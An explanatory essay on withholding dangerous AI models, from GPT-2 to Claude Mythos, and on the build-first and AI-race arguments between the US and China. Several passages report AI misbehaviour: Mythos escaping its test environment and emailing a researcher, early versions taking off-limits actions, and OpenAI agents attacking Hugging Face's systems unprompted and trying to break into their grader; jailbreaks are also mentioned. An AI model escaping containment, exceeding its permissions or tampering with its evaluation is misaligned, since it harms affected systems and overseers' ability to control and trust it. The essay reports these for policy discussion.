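# Does withholding dangerous AI models justify racing to build them first?

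## How AI developers have withheld models, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

Withholding an AI model means declining to make a finished model generally available. Developers have several times cited danger as their reason for doing so. The two best-known cases are GPT-2, a text generator that the American company OpenAI announced in February 2019, and Claude Mythos Preview, a model highly skilled at breaking into software, which its competitor Anthropic announced in April 2026. Some people conclude from such cases that a careful company, or the United States, should build dangerous models before anyone else does, because they can't withhold a model that somebody else owns. Others think the race to be first causes the danger, and some doubt that the models were so dangerous.

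### How release works, and the ways of holding back

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability that exists at the time, so the label applies to different models each year. GPT-2 set records on language tests in 2019. In *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), the programmer Simon Willison noted that anyone could by then train a model of its class from scratch for around $20.

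GPT-2 and Mythos Preview are both large language models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts the next word of a text well. The developer ends up with a very large file of these numbers, and releasing the model means choosing who can use that file and how.

The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* has examples of three common ways to release a model. OpenAI put GPT-3 behind a programming interface, or API, through which other companies' software sends requests and gets answers. It launched ChatGPT as a product that anyone could use directly. Meta released its LLaMA models as open-weight models, whose weights people can download. These approaches differ in how much control the developer keeps. With a product or an API, the weights stay on machines the developer controls, so it can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts.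 Nobody can recall an open-weight model after the first download, and users can remove its safeguards.

A developer can withhold a model partly or completely. It can delay the release of a finished model while testing continues. It can stage the release, publishing smaller versions first and larger ones later, with time in between to see how people use them. It can offer gated access, giving the model only to chosen users, such as companies that defend widely used software. It can sell the public a version with safeguards, such as filters that block requests about hacking or biology, and let a few trusted customers have the version without them. It can restrict the model to internal use, where only its own staff work with it, including on research for the next model. Or it can abandon the release. Developers often combine these approaches or move from one to another over time.

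Developers made each of these choices after training the model, so they still had it. A company can use a model it withholds to write code and run experiments, thieves can try to steal the weights, and competitors learn from the announcement that such a model can be built. None of that happens when a developer declines to train the model. A company could withhold every model it builds and still develop the next one as fast as it can, though talk of "holding back" tends to blur the difference between not releasing a model and not training it.

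### GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI when it built GPT-2, later recalled the company of that time as a fairly obscure research lab (*Import AI 375*, 2024). GPT-2 could continue a prompt for a page or more in fairly coherent English. But even on subjects that appeared often in its training data, it produced reasonable text only about half the time, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

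OpenAI feared that people would use models like GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing. It therefore withheld the full model's weights, training data and training code, and released a much smaller version with a technical paper.

OpenAI expected others to reproduce GPT-2, and wrote that some researchers already had the technical capacity to do so. By withholding the full model, it hoped to limit how many organisations would do this at first and to give AI researchers more time to discuss what such systems meant. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It also wrote that nobody could control this kind of research without slowing AI progress as a whole. People on several sides of the later debate made the same point.

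In May 2019 OpenAI moved from refusing to release the full GPT-2 model to releasing it in stages. According to MIT Technology Review, the February version was 8% of the full model's size and the May version was roughly a quarter. OpenAI reasoned that the May version added little danger because many others could already train something as good. It gave the two larger versions to partners who studied misuse, and in August it released a version about half the full size.

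OpenAI reported in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and that the chip maker Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. Some of these groups also withheld large models. The software company Hugging Face decided against releasing a large GPT-2 model, and researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI kept back the large versions of their own text generator, Grover. For about six months, nobody published a model of GPT-2's full size, although several organisations could have.

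In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues described how two master's students at Brown University, with no earlier experience in language modelling, rebuilt the full-size GPT-2 that OpenAI had withheld. The students used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and put the weights online. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, which it was not. They also argued that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, so publishing one would help people detect it. The students had to reconstruct the training data as well, and their version stayed in use longer than the model. Gokaslan said in Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) that the dataset had become a de facto industry standard because OpenAI never released the original.

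OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November 2019, nine months after announcing it, and said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, one of its partners, had shown that extremists could tune the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. But in a Cornell University survey, people rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the version already public (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10), so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk.

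It is hard to say what the delay achieved. The quiet nine months could mean that the model was too weak to do much harm, that the delay helped, or that misuse went unnoticed. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. The engineer Chip Huyen, whom The Decoder quotes, thought at the time that the staged release had not been very useful because others could easily replicate the work, though she saw some value in the precedent. Clark later drew a broader lesson from it, writing in a passage Willison reproduces that the harms people forecast from a good understanding of the technology eventually arrive, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting when, on what scale and how severely.

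For some years afterwards, developers mostly released their models instead of withholding them. They first tested the models, trained them to refuse dangerous requests, and published the test results.

### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

Three of the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, no developer since GPT-2 had delayed the general release of a major language model for fear of its effect on society.

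The fear this time concerned software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can exploit. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

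To attack a system, someone must find a flaw and then write an exploit, the code that makes use of it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, wrote that Anthropic had been most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits as well as find flaws, and to join the pieces into a complete attack. On a test built from flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous best model produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test covered only one of Firefox's layers of defence, as Understanding AI pointed out, and most of the successes used two flaws that Mozilla has since fixed, so these exploits would not have taken over a real user's computer.

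Anthropic had better evidence that Claude Mythos was dangerous than OpenAI had for GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI predicted harms, while Anthropic could name flaws it had found in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and the Linux kernel that the software's maintainers had already fixed. Outsiders still could not check most of Anthropic's claim in April, because it withheld the details of the more than 99% of its findings that had not been fixed. However, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the model was a step up on earlier ones in the institute's own tests.

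Anthropic attributes the model's hacking skill to its general strength in coding and reasoning. If that is right, any developer who trains a good enough coding model should expect it to be good at hacking too. Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread before long, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. It wanted to give defenders a head start, meaning time to use a capability before attackers got access to something similar.

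Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave eleven launch partners access to Claude Mythos: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Participants were allowed to use the model only for cybersecurity work, such as scanning their own systems and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, five times the price of the company's previous best model. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report publicly within 90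 days on what it had learned.

Anthropic's own rules did not require it to withhold Mythos. The company has a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and had judged those risks to be low under it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports its tests of the model, states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". An appendix to the policy does contain a related idea. According to Understanding AI's summary, if no competitor has released a model with significant capabilities, Anthropic will delay its own until it has a strong argument for going ahead or has lost its lead. But by the company's account, withholding Mythos was voluntary, so it was also free to reverse the decision.

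Anthropic's staff still used the withheld model themselves, starting with an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the official announcement. The company was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review before it let staff use the model widely, the first time it had held such a review. In a separate risk update, Anthropic treated use inside an organisation as a hazard in its own right, because a model with enough access could tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions, such as by altering safety research results. In testing and early use, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview behaved better than its predecessors on nearly every measure. However, early versions on rare occasions took actions that were clearly off limits, and the model's skill made these lapses more serious.

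Danger may not have been Anthropic's only reason for withholding Mythos. Understanding AI suggested that the company probably lacked the computing capacity to serve such a large model to everyone, and that withholding it from the general market also kept it from most competitors, who study each other's releases closely. These reasons are compatible with a sincere fear of misuse, and they made it easier to hold the model back. Some critics went further and said the warning was publicity.

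On 9 June 2026, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic made this class of model generally available by releasing a newer model in two forms. It described Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5 as the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that existing Mythos Preview users would receive Mythos 5. In October Anthropic opened a wider programme with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply, and moved the Glasswing members into it. The company had said from the start that it wanted to offer such models at scale once it had working safeguards, so these releases followed its original plan.

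### The build-first argument

Anthropic also wrote in its April announcement that the arrival of these cyber capabilities was another reason the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

The build-first argument generalizes from this. On this view, dangerous capabilities will arrive no matter who builds them, and only the developer or country that reaches one first can withhold it while everyone else prepares. A careful developer, or the United States, should therefore reach them first and keep its lead.

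People have responded in four ways. Some accept the argument and want careful developers to stay ahead. Some support racing but oppose withholding models, which they think slows progress. Others say the race itself creates the danger. Still others don't believe the warnings and consider them advertising.

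## The case for building first in order to hold back

The build-first argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A dangerous capability is coming whoever builds it. If one developer declines, another will get there soon afterwards.
2. Whoever gets there first can withhold the model from the public and give it to defenders, who then have time to prepare.
3. The likely runner-up would take less care, and would either release the model widely or use it to attack.
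4. So the careful party must be first.

Someone who accepts this argument can agree that a model like Claude Mythos is dangerous to build and still think it more dangerous to let somebody else build it first. A critic therefore has to show more than that the careful developer is taking a risk. They have to show that this risk is bigger than the one it replaces, or that one of the argument's premises is false.

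Mythos gives the premises some support. The first follows if Anthropic is right that hacking skill comes with coding skill. Withholding also seems to have helped some defenders. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, who had access to Mythos, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

Even if the capability is coming anyway, building it first can help others develop it sooner. Suppose a runner-up would need two years on its own, but only six months if it could learn from the leader's work. By building first, the leader would bring the runner-up's version eighteen months closer. Something like this may be happening between the United States and China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind if they had no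 American work to follow.

The argument also depends on three assumptions that the list leaves out:

- **The leader does hold back.** It has to do so even when a release would earn a great deal of money or a competitor is about to sell something similar. "Whether developers hold back when it costs them" looks at the record, including Anthropic's changed commitment to pause.
- **The lead lasts long enough.** Defenders need time to find flaws, write fixes and get people to install them. "How much time holding a model back buys" tests this for software, and "Whether slowing down would give China the lead" asks how far ahead the United States is.
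- **Racing does not itself remove the care.** A company that drops most of its safety testing in order to stay ahead may reach the capability first and no longer be the careful party. "The case against racing as an answer to danger" takes this up, along with formal models of races.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's paper, published on 14 May 2026, five weeks after the company announced Mythos, is the fullest statement of the build-first argument as applied to countries. It describes two ways 2028 might look. Anthropic expects AI systems powerful enough to transform economies and armies by then. In the first scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the lead is growing. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China compensates by adopting AI faster at home and selling it more cheaply abroad.

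Anthropic argues in the paper that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model as capable as Mythos before an American one did, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to a system that can find software flaws and chain them together without human help. The party could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. Anthropic adds that a government in control of a new military capability could deploy it within weeks.

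The fear here is that China would use such a model in secret, rather than that a careless company would release it to everyone. That would require the Chinese Communist Party to obtain a private company's model and choose to attack with it before, or as well as, repairing China's own systems. As evidence, Anthropic says the Party already uses AI to hack companies and governments around the world. This makes the scenario plausible, though nobody can observe what would have happened.

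Chinese officials can make the same argument for China building first. *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the senior Chinese security official Chen Yixin warned that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten China's political security and critical information infrastructure. Anthropic's paper quotes a Chinese security analyst who compared Mythos to a Gatling gun and China's preparations to sharpening swords. If each country considers itself the careful one, the argument gives both a reason to race.

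Anthropic thinks responsibility for the most advanced AI should lie with elected governments rather than authoritarian ones, because authoritarian rulers have always depended on human enforcers and powerful AI could do that work instead. Even if this is persuasive, it only addresses who should hold power. An elected government could be better suited to hold a dangerous model and still test it badly.

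In the paper, Anthropic also argues that in a close race, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release models quickly and skip safety measures, and governments would hesitate to regulate them for fear of falling behind. On this view, a large lead makes the leader safer because it can move more slowly. Critics of racing accept that close competition makes people careless, but they disagree with Anthropic about whether trying to pull ahead relieves the pressure or adds to it.

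Anthropic also cites figures to argue that Chinese laboratories take less care than American ones. By its account, only 3 of the 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) risks. It also cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's refusals, on R1-0528, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models CAISI used for comparison. Anthropic also points to an independent assessment from April 2026, in which Kimi K2.5, by the Chinese company Moonshot, failed to refuse requests about CBRN weapons far more often than leading American models did.

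The CAISI result is the most useful of these because CAISI gave the same requests to both countries' models. But R1-0528 dates from May 2025, so it was a year old when Anthropic cited the result, and CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments. The count of 3 in 13 covers only what laboratories publish, and a laboratory can test its models without telling anyone. Both results about refusals concern models that the developer had already decided to release. They are good evidence that Chinese developers guard their public models less well, but weaker evidence about what a Chinese developer would do with a model like Mythos, which it might well keep to itself.

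Anthropic notes that Chinese laboratories often release the weights of powerful models, but seem to be starting to keep their best models private. If this continues, there is less reason to fear that a Chinese equivalent of Mythos would be released for anyone to download, and the case for building first depends more on what the Chinese state would do with it.

The lead of 12 to 24 months is a goal. In May Anthropic estimated that the actual American lead was "at least several months", and called such estimates uncertain. It thinks a larger lead is possible because of the American advantage in computing power. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced chips to China, and Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that the Chinese chip maker Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It believes Chinese laboratories keep up by smuggling chips,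 renting restricted chips in foreign data centres, and training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). It wants the US government to stop these practices and to promote American AI abroad.

These policies would also benefit Anthropic's business, so the company has a stake in the answer, though it may still be right. Chinese models often cost a fraction of what American ones do and threaten to take customers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

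Anthropic writes that with a lead of that size, China would not match a breakthrough American model of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies would have time to set the rules. The company wants the lead for many other reasons, including military deterrence, bargaining power with Beijing and worldwide sales. Holding dangerous models back is a fairly small part of the paper. Anthropic also wants democracies to adopt AI faster and American companies to export it widely, so any withholding would have to be brief or limited to the most dangerous abilities.

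Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good, whereas Anthropic expects a continuing contest. This makes the build-first argument more demanding than it first appears. Building Mythos first doesn't ensure that the careful party will also build the next model first, so the argument requires that party to be first, and to stay careful, with each new model.

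### Careful companies and careful countries

Anthropic also makes a version of the argument about companies, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the "race to the top". People understand the phrase in two ways. The more common reading, which the computer scientist David Bau gives in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (2026), is building the most powerful AI first, so that a company concerned with safety sets the norms for everyone else.

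Bau wrote his essay on 8 April 2026, the day after Anthropic announced Mythos, and he presents the model as a vindication of building first in order to hold back. He had always liked Anthropic but found this rationale a little odd, and even convenient. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 had seemed to him to be for show, because the model turned out to be harmless and OpenAI had nothing to lose. Mythos changed his mind for two reasons. First, it had proved dangerous in the laboratory. By Bau's account, it broke out of its isolated test environment and reached the open internet, and the researcher Sam Bowman found out when it emailed him. Second, Anthropic had something to lose by holding back, since it was competing fiercely with OpenAI for a large and growing market in coding tools.

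Bau ends more cautiously than he begins. He writes that the race to the top is working "at least so far", and he expects investors and the national security establishment to press Anthropic to end what he calls its pause. He was right to be cautious, because nine weeks later Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards. Anthropic had also paused only the release, and its staff kept using the model.

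A larger gap in the evidence is that Bau had seen only one company, Anthropic, hold back one model for one day. That supports the claim that a careful company can be first and still restrain itself, but it doesn't show that the company can set norms. Norms require other companies to follow, and nobody could have known on 8 April whether they would.

In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the reading of Bau and many others, who take the phrase to mean hurrying to finish a safe system before a careless rival finishes a dangerous one. He means that a company shows by example that responsible practices are possible, and that competition for staff, customers and good press then pushes its rivals to copy them. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice led them to choose Anthropic. After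 a few candidates do this, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

This version of the argument doesn't require the careful company to be first. Amodei says the strategy works to some extent for a company that is behind, though a leader has more influence over the others. He admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and says the company has several times given up revenue or a good part of its commercial lead for its mission.

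The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is in two races at once, one towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and one on safety. It runs the first to gain influence over the second, and its rivals copy it in both. He asks, in effect, why Anthropic should speed up the race to be first if a company can set an example from second place. He would still object if Anthropic's example worked perfectly, because he considers its standards far too low. The case for Amodei's strategy depends on whether the leader's extra influence is worth the extra speed. Amodei says that leading helps, but he doesn't estimate how much it helps or how much it accelerates the field.

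The argument about companies and the argument about countries can each hold without the other. If China had no AI industry, a careful American company could still worry that a careless American competitor would build something like Mythos first and sell it to anyone. If the United States held all its AI companies to the same strict safety rules, it would no longer matter much which of them came first, but the case for keeping ahead of China would not change.

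Competition among American companies can also make it harder for the United States to stay ahead of China. When Anthropic races OpenAI, both move faster, and Chinese laboratories that learn from American models may move faster too. A national lead doesn't put the careful company in front, because the United States could be two years ahead of China with its least careful developer in the lead. It also wouldn't remove the pressure that Anthropic describes in its paper. Two American companies a few weeks apart would have the same reasons to skip safety tests however far behind China was, unless they found some way to stop racing each other.

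### Spending the lead on caution

Four months after the paper on 2028, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on safety can keep up. He calls this pacing and distinguishes it from a halt. Companies would keep training models but would take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

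Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. He writes that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026 because AI systems now help to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His other reason is that a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked Hugging Face's computers that summer without being asked to. The agents also tried to break into the system that was grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group that behaved as badly could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

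Withholding a model from the public does not protect against harm it does before release. AI agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating them, so restricting public access would not have helped. The build-first argument relies on the developer being careful once the model exists, when it decides who may use it. If a model can do harm during training or testing, the developer has to be careful earlier, and that takes time during development.

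Amodei still wants the United States ahead. In a passage quoted by the education writer Bauschard (2026) in *The Race to What?*, he says that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that even if they avoided an accident they could "militarily dominate democracies". But he now treats the lead as time that companies can use to slow down. In his view, companies in democracies can slow down by as much as they are ahead, but if they slow by more, China overtakes them.

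Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead, and its companies together spend 9 extra months making their next models safe. If China's speed doesn't change, 3 months of the lead remain. Defenders get only those 3 months as a head start, so each month spent making a model safe leaves one less for protecting everyone else from copies of it. More of the lead would remain if Chinese laboratories slowed down when they had fewer new American models to learn from, as ChinaTalk argues they would.

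Amodei believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He considers this consistent with his earlier doubts about slowing down. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought that models were too weak to teach researchers much about how powerful AI goes wrong, and he compares the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says researchers can learn a great deal from current models. According to NDTV, he wants the lead to be "as large as possible". An extra year or two is about the size of the lead that Anthropic proposed in May, and much longer than the six or seven months that ChinaTalk estimates China is behind.

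So he has to widen the lead to gain time for holding back. His measures resemble those in the May paper: restrictions on chips and chip-making machines, action against smuggling and remote access to data centres, and better protection against theft of model weights. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he expects these measures to widen the American lead over the next three to five years. That timing fits poorly with a danger he thinks could arrive in 6 to 12 months, because companies would at first have only the lead they already hold.

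The plan has three steps, which Amodei says need not come strictly in order.

**Embedded evaluators** are outside teams, from organisations such as the research group METR, with lasting, employee-like access to each leading AI company. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Their main purpose is to make promises checkable, because a company is unlikely to slow down if it can't tell whether its rivals have. Anthropic committed to this whether or not other companies did. OpenAI then made the same commitment, which is a better example of a race to the top than anything Bau could point to in April. But by December, in Zvi's judgement, the companies were giving evaluators less than full employee-like access,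 partly to protect their intellectual property.

Under **democratic coordination**, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. This is the step that would deal with the race between American companies. It is legally difficult because competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that Amodei wants an exemption. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that laws can take time and that companies should meanwhile set standards together voluntarily.

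The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Kumari describes possible agreements ranging from a ban on certain dangerous uses, through shared testing and a global standards body, to a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks a broad agreement to slow AI as a whole would be much harder, because each side would gain so much by cheating. Any deal would need strong verification, or would have to be narrow enough that cheating could not give either side a decisive military advantage.

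The last step is in tension with the rest, because Amodei needs China's cooperation to slow AI worldwide but also wants to restrict its access to chips so that it falls further behind. The Chinese foreign ministry called his warnings fearmongering, and The Korea Times reports that the state-run *Global Times* described the essay as a "Cold War playbook". Anthropic had argued in May that talks with China go best when the United States has a large advantage. The first reactions from Beijing did not support this claim, though it may be true of bargaining in general.

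The speed limit would also be hard to verify. Amodei models it on SALT, the American and Soviet talks on limiting nuclear arms. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where an AI is answering everyday questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but only if China let them in.

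Bauschard's more basic complaint is that Amodei never defines the lead. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other used more AI in its factories, and an American company's advantage in September could be gone in October. If companies may slow down by exactly the amount of their lead, somebody has to decide which capability to measure and then measure the lead in months. The vagueness does little harm when people use "lead" loosely to mean that America is doing well. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. He also notes that Amodei worries about AI escaping human control, yet assumes in the passages on China that it will obey whichever government owns it.

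Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the United States' lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would have the United States resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race whatever happened, and then as slowly as it could without losing. This fallback accepts part of the build-first argument. Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety needs and whether to seek a deal before using the lead or while using it.

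In November Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His first reason was that authoritarian states must not build AI first. President Trump shares that fear but draws the opposite conclusion about speed. Two days after the September essay, according to The Korea Times, he called efforts to slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

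## The case for racing without holding back

Trump gave his reasons on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay appeared. According to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he worried about giving up America's edge over China and said that winning would help address the risks of AI. He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no details, and he didn't explain how winning would help. Perhaps he meant that the country with the strongest AI would also have the strongest defences.

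People who share this view agree with Anthropic that the United States must lead, but not that the purpose of leading is to withhold models. So they don't have to show that a company will restrain itself when restraint is expensive, or that a few months' delay gives defenders enough time. But they need another reason to lead and another way to deal with dangerous models.

### Strength from building fast and selling widely

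Trump wrote on 14 September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Scribner (2026), *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). Later that week, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said that "we should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anyone else" (The Business Times (2026), *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there's '0% chance' that world will end*). Huang's argument for speed therefore doesn't depend on competition with China.

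David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI czar and still advises him on technology, defines winning more specifically as having the world run on American chips, models and software rather than Chinese ones. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, develops this idea in *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World's Global Superpowers*, a Daily Wire commentary on Anthropic's policy paper. He argues that most businesses don't need the best model and would rather have 80% of its ability at 20% of the cost (his figures are illustrative). He therefore fears that China will flood the world with "good enough" AI, and that companies and governments will build on it and stay with it, even if American models remain the most capable.

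If winning means having the most users, restrictions can make it harder to win. On 12 June 2026 the White House barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos, after Amazon reported a jailbreak in Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models because it could not easily comply. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, argues in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) that the episode showed other countries the danger of depending on American AI, and that some may choose Chinese systems instead.

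However, Leamer's own point about price weakens the case against withholding. If most customers are content with 80% of the best model's ability, an American company can withhold its most dangerous model and still compete for them with its other models. It would lose much more business if it withheld everything it built, but nobody in this debate proposes that.

Widely released models also reach rivals. Chinese laboratories can learn by distillation from any American model on sale, and they can download any open-weight one. ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that when Sacks defended Chinese open-weight models in July 2026, he named two American companies, Thinking Machines and Cursor, that had built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A Chinese company, or the Chinese army, could use an American open-weight model in the same way. This matters less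 to someone who measures the lead by number of customers, but it's a serious problem for Trump, who also wants American AI to stay ahead of everyone else's.

Supporters of racing disagree about how much American technology to sell to China. Huang objects to bans on these sales. Sacks has argued that Chinese AI running on American chips is better than China learning to make its own. Leamer supports stricter action against chip smuggling, though he doubts that export controls alone can win the contest. The Trump administration let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in December 2025. But Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that in November 2026 the administration moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres in five other countries.

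### How the race with China came to Washington

American fears of losing an AI race began in 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things people can. He said OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, questioned by the Senate about Facebook's handling of personal data, warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

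The idea also had supporters in government. In 2021 a national commission chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, partly because some officials believed that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others permanently. Amodei has been among the chief advocates of these restrictions.

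In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration and the next day ran a full-page ad in *The Washington Post*. The ad read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War," above a code that linked to a five-point plan. Wang had warned Congress that China was outspending the United States on AI, and his company had won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022.

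Companies have also used the race to oppose regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman later launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration on AI policy, and used China to justify requests for both faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules.

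Companies profit from the idea of a race, but that doesn't make it false, and Transformer accepts that some people who promote the idea are sincere. Transformer also has an interest to declare, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic, although the article criticises Amodei along with everyone else.

The article's better evidence is about what China is doing. The government's main AI plan focuses on getting industries to use the technology and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one place, as it would probably have to for a serious attempt at AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI say they want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American counterparts.

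This evidence counts against the view that the two governments are racing to build the same system, and it fits Leamer's account much better, though China could change its plans or keep some secret. If China mainly wants AI used throughout its own economy and other countries', the contest is over adoption, and an American company wouldn't win it by rushing to build the next Mythos.

Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, now gives safety more weight. In September 2026 he wrote that alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, could be "the gating factor for scaling" (The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*).

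### Wide access as a defence

Advocates of open-weight models say that restricting a powerful model leaves most defenders without it. Small hospitals and town water companies were unlikely to be among the first users of Mythos Preview, though attackers might target them. With an open-weight model, they could search their own systems for flaws without asking permission or sending their data to another company.

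The Stimson Center makes a related argument but doesn't want anyone to race. It expects restrictions to work only briefly, because the researcher Nathan Lambert estimates that open models are 6 to 9 months behind the best closed ones. By that estimate, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as Mythos by about the middle of 2027. Stimson would rather spend time and money on fixing software faster, since Mythos is good at finding flaws but people still have to get the fixes made and installed. It notes that the Trump administration has instead proposed cutting $700 million from the US government's cybersecurity agency. It also argues that a large community of outside developers may spot problems that one company's staff would miss.

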